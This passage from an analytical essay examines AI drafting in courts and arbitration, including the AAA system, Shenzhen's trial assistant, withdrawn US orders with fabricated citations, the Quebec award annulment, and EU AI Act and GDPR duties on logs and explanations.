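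Citations to the record let the arbitrator open the cited invoice or contract and check that it supports the draft. The legal basis is harder to trace. The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that developers refined it with expert-labelled examples. Neither description includes a search for particular past awards in each new dispute. If earlier awards influence a result only through training, a log of the dispute will not list them. The parties would also have trouble reading them, since the AAA treats this material as confidential. Earlier awards do not generally bind a later arbitrator, so a losing party may want to know how much they affected the result.

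The parties do not see the draft award either, so although they can correct a bad summary, they cannot compare the draft with the final award to see what the human arbitrator changed. The AAA responds that the human arbitrator must detect and correct any deficiencies, and that the award is the arbitrator's own. This makes clear who is responsible, but it does not help a party who suspects that an improper factor influenced the draft.

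Quinn Emanuel reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The AAA's claimed savings of 20% to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost came from early testing. No one appears to have published a test of whether the drafts depend on the documents they cite. A party might be able to run a rough test with a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the same analytical reasoning to one party's submission and returns a non-binding outcome. The party could submit two versions that differ in a single document and compare the outcomes, but it would have to run each version several times. The result might not hold once the other side's evidence is in the file.

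### Reasons after the decision in Shenzhen

In 2024, the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, built a trial assistant based on language models. Its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to court figures reported by Zheng (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The court said that dozens of other Chinese cities would introduce the system. The increase may have other causes, such as changes in staffing or the mix of cases, and the figures measure only speed.

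*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a pattern in which a judge makes an initial decision, a large language model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this pattern to remain typical.

In this sequence, the judge makes the initial decision before the model retrieves anything, so the retrieval cannot affect it. The cited sources may support the decision, and the judge may have had some of them in mind, but the model's reasons are post-rationalizations by design, like GLARE's reasoning paths. These reasons can still affect the outcome if the judge reconsiders the decision while revising them.

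The arrangement leaves the choice of outcome with the judge, but it may weaken a useful check. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes find that the argument for their chosen result does not work. A model told to justify that result may produce a fluent argument anyway. As with GLARE's paths, the court could test for this by having the model justify the opposite result.

China's official policy is that AI may only assist. Caixin Global (2026) traces this principle to a December 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court and reports that the court's president repeated it in March 2026. The president of the Shenzhen court likewise calls its system a supportive tool, according to Newsgd. The Supreme People's Court has also introduced its own legal language model, Faxin. In *AI for China's Courts*, Sprick (2026) considers Faxin a significant step towards using AI throughout the legal system.

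The policy protects the judge's control over the result, but a party cannot learn from it how much of the published reasoning came from the model. To find out, an appeal court would need the judge's initial decision, the sources the model received, the model's draft and the judge's changes. As with the AAA's system, there appears to be no published test in which someone altered the sources and measured the effect.

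### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Both later confirmed that staff had used generative AI.

The first order, in the *CorMedix* securities case in New Jersey, attributed to the defendants two statements that they were not alleged to have made. Defence lawyers also found quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and cases whose outcomes the order misstated, according to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025). The judge explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake (Neals, 2025).

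The second order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public education. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that an appeals court later said the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, quoted four phrases not in the statute, and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. The judge, Wingate (2025), wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that this draft too had not gone through the usual review.

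Wingate replaced the order within days, but the corrected version still cited a nonexistent case. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the later preliminary injunction and sent the case to a different judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

A log of everything the AI tool retrieved would have helped with some of these errors more than others.

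| Error | What a retrieval log could show |
|---|---|
| Citation of a nonexistent case | The case is missing from the retrieved sources, which is a reason to look it up |
| Quotations that are not in the cited decisions or statute | The quoted words are missing, if the log keeps the full text |
| Wrong outcome for a real case | The correct text was available, but a person still has to read it |
| People and organisations who were not parties | Possibly where the names came from; the court's own file shows that they are wrong |
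| Supreme Court precedent that the appeals court held the judge had misread | Only that the model had the precedent |

The log would have helped only if someone had kept it and compared it with the draft. Grassley asked both judges to identify the tool, its version and exactly how staff had used it. Both named the tool and briefly described its use, but neither gave the version, the prompts or the output. When an intern uses a public chatbot without telling anyone, the court may have no log.

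The faulty Mississippi order was hard to preserve. Wingate removed it from public view and refused the state's request to restore it as a superseded order. According to Robinson, the Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

Neither episode shows whether the outcome depended on the false material. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025) reports that the judge in *CorMedix* again declined to dismiss the suit in the corrected opinion. This resembles a removal test in which the answer stays the same, but it is weak evidence because the same judge made both decisions and may have been reluctant to reverse the first. Wingate called the Mississippi errors "clerical" and later said they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment on the merits. Outsiders cannot test this claim, but because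 the case was reassigned, the next judge could decide it without relying on the claim.

Both judges have tightened their procedures. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case so that the reviewer can confirm that the case exists and check whether it supports the draft. Neals now has a written policy banning generative AI in research and drafting. The ban cannot keep AI out of chambers completely because, as Neals notes, common research tools now contain AI functions that users cannot avoid. Both judges' citation checkers also use AI.

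The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarises interim national guidance from July 2025, which warns judges against delegating core functions to AI and recommends that users independently verify all AI output and consider disclosing their use of AI. The summary does not mention keeping prompts or search results.

In both cases, well-resourced opponents found the errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley fears that the truth might never have come out if a litigant had been poor or had no lawyer. Automatic checks that compare each citation and quotation with a stored source would help unrepresented litigants most, but these litigants would still need help if a court misread a real case.

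### An award annulled in Quebec

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the claimants had missed a 90-day contractual deadline. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the award relied on court decisions and scholarly works that do not exist. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

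The court did not treat every false citation as enough to invalidate an award. Mondaq lists three considerations: the nature of the breach, whether it affected the integrity of the proceedings, and its impact on the award. The court found that the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and concluded that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision.

The third consideration is close to asking whether the decision depended on the authorities, but the court answered it by reading the award. The authorities were the only case law and scholarship offered as legal support, so the written reasoning failed without them. The arbitrator might still have enforced the deadline based on the contract alone. Wolters Kluwer's analysis says only that the claimants could reasonably believe that verification might have led to a different result. This is a much lower standard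 than a counterfactual test, and probably a fair one, since nobody can rerun the arbitrator's decision to see whether it would change.

Legal systems differ on how much a party must prove. Courts that apply the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, usually require a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. Some require the party to show that the outcome would have been different without the defect. If the AI system keeps logs, a party could obtain evidence of this by removing the false authority and generating the draft again. This would test only the model's contribution, because the human arbitrator may have had other reasons for adopting the draft.

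The Quebec court also held that a decision's legitimacy rests on reasons that the decision-maker provides, not on a rationalization from outside. The practice in Shenzhen fits awkwardly with this principle because the judge makes the decision but a model writes the first draft of the reasons. A judge who revises the draft carefully might make the reasons their own, but one who approves it after a quick reading has arguably delegated the justification.

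The problem in Quebec was also unusually easy to detect because the authorities were invented. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if the award contained no such errors. An arbitrator who copies an AI-generated draft with accurate citations has delegated just as much, but the award will pass every check of whether the cited authorities exist and support its claims.

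### Whether citations and reasons help reviewers

All these arrangements rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Engel and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the human judge in the loop "can only do so much". Few experiments have tested this with lawyers, and none seem to have had judges review AI drafts with and without citations.

In the closest legal experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students completed six legal tasks using a legal research tool with retrieval, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both AI tools improved the quality of the work on several tasks. Students handed in about as much invented material with the retrieval tool as without AI, but more with o1-preview. Retrieval may therefore keep errors out of finished work. But the two tools differed in many ways, so it is unclear whether visible citations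 helped students catch mistakes or the retrieval tool made fewer.

Experiments outside legal practice suggest that explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a model differently. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people received a model's recommendations on tasks that included questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on general questions. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources.

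If this carries over to courts, a judge reviewing a draft would do better with the source passages beside each statement than with a longer argument. It may not carry over, because visible sources help only when the reviewer reads them. Judges have more training than the participants, but they also have heavy caseloads, and checking a legal authority can take far longer than opening a web page.

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Regular users may have learned when the tools are reliable, or people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use it. A survey of trust cannot show whether regular users catch more errors. Researchers could test error detection directly by planting faults in draft judgments, varying whether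 reviewers see reasons, citations or full passages, and counting how many faulty drafts they approve.

### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so a product like the AAA's could fall under it if offered in the EU.

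Engel and colleagues write that delegating decisions outright to AI is illegal under the Act, but the Act's text is less direct. Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, does not include automated judging. The statement that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity" is in recital 61, which guides interpretation but does not create a separate duty. Other laws, including constitutional rules on who may act as a judge, may prohibit delegation more clearly.

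The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12), and both the provider and the court or other body using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). These rules only partly ensure that a decision can be traced to its sources. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for certain biometric systems, such as the database searched and the input that produced a match, but not for judicial systems. A provider might therefore log the time of each search but not the passages retrieved. The six-month minimum is also short, since many appeals take longer.

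Article 13 requires instructions that enable the user to interpret the system's output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the output and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties make it easier for a judge to check whether the cited sources support the draft, but they do not require anyone to test whether those sources affected it. Article 26 requires users of a system that makes or helps make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to it.

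Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An explanation of the system's role should include some information about how much the judge depended on it, because a judge may adopt the system's draft or ignore it. An explanation of the "main elements" may be incomplete. In the second trace of the phone case, a court could name force and the fingers case as the main elements without knowing that the man's record had also changed the output.

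A provider can avoid most of these duties if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Article 6 extends this exemption to systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. The provider of a system like Shenzhen's might argue that the judge has already decided and that the model only improves the write-up. A court might well reject that argument, because reasons are part of a judgment. But it is odd that the provider of the design with the weakest link between sources and decision could argue for lighter regulation.

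The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The agreement needed formal adoption to change the law, so readers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the later date. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but because it applies only to high-risk systems, it may have little effect until the rules that classify them apply.

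The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes further on dependence in one respect. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

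The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about how credit scores usually work would not be enough. The Court also suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result, a counterfactual test. If the explanation involves trade secrets, the company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

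In the phone case, an explanation of this kind would show the man that the output changes from robbery to snatching when the line about his record is deleted. He probably could not demand it under the GDPR. Criminal proceedings fall under a separate directive, whose right of access does not expressly include the logic of a decision. The GDPR right also concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and a judge's review may take a case outside it. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court held that an automated score can itself be such a decision if the person who receives it "draws strongly" on it. It is unsettled whether that reasoning extends to a judge who signs a model's draft.

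| Duty | Question it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping event logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provenance | Whether the log includes the retrieved passages |
| Instructions and human oversight (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Support, indirectly | Whether the draft depended on its sources |
| Explaining the system's role and the main elements (AI Act, Article 86) | Dependence, and part of completeness | Influences that nobody identified as main elements |
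| Explaining the logic actually applied (GDPR, Article 15) | Dependence on personal data | Most criminal cases, and decisions with real human involvement |
| Giving reasons for a judgment (procedural and human rights law) | Support | What caused the judge or the model to reach the result |

None of these duties expressly requires an operator to show that the stated reasons include every input that influenced the decision. Outside Europe, some rules focus on who makes the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that California had moved closer to becoming the first US state to ban arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Such a rule raises the problem of proof that the Quebec case avoided.

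### Justification or causal explanation

The last row of the table reflects a long-standing view that courts owe the public judgments with reasons that the parties can dispute and a higher court can review. On this view, a judgment need not report the judge's mental processes, which the judge may not know. A court that uses AI should meet the same standard, and an appeal court would have no use for an account of activations or removal scores.

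Despite its name, De Martim's "causal traceability" is a version of this view, because it concerns the official acts behind a text and not what went on inside the model. De Martim limits it to identifying the applicable law and excludes questions of fact and judicial discretion. In the phone case, it would guarantee the right versions of Articles 263 and 267 but would not explain why the model treated a tug as violence.

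The duty to give reasons can also affect a decision before anyone reviews it. Engel and colleagues describe a middle position in the debate over legal doctrine, on which judges pursue their own preferences but must choose results they can defend in legal terms. Human judges are also constrained by things like their reputation among colleagues and hopes of promotion. Engel and colleagues point out that these other constraints don't apply to a model. Their experiment gives little reason to think that having to defend a result in legal terms constrains a model either, since telling models to reason within an outline of the doctrine had no detectable effect on outcomes.

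Reviewing a judgment's reasons works best when the law allows only one result, because an appeal court can then correct a wrong result without knowing why the model reached it. Review is weaker when the law allows several results, as in sentencing or in borderline cases like the tug on the phone. For example, an appeal court might accept either three or four years for the same fraud. If the model chose between them based on the defendant's birthplace, either judgment would still contain adequate reasons and survive an appeal.

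Human judges are also influenced by factors they do not mention, as the war crimes experiment suggested. The objection to treating a model the same way is that its influences are systematic and repeat across cases. Suppose 500 judges use the same model and each handle 744 cases a year, the Shenzhen average. An improper factor that changes the result in 1% of cases would then change about 3,720 results a year, all in the same direction.

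A simple model shows why sharing one system matters. Let each of *n* judges have a personal leaning that is zero on average and has variance σ². Then

Variance of the court's average leaning, independent judges = σ² / *n*

Variance of the court's average leaning, judges who all adopt one model's leaning = σ²

Harsh and lenient leanings mostly cancel out across a court when judges decide independently, but not when they rely on the same model. Individual defendants may suffer from these leanings either way, but with a shared model, an appeal to another judge who uses it may not help. Real judges are not fully independent, because they share training and social prejudices, so the difference is smaller in practice. The Shenzhen pattern would reduce it further, provided that the judge truly decides before consulting the model.

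Defenders of the traditional view can reply that a model's consistency makes its leanings easier to find and correct than a judge's, since an auditor can rerun the same files. This is a good argument for using models carefully, but it also weakens the analogy with human judges. Courts accept a judge's reasons without causal evidence partly because they have no practical way to obtain that evidence.

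An individual appeal is unlikely to produce causal evidence about a model, because the defendant sees only one judgment and, in most systems, only the operator has the files needed to rerun it.
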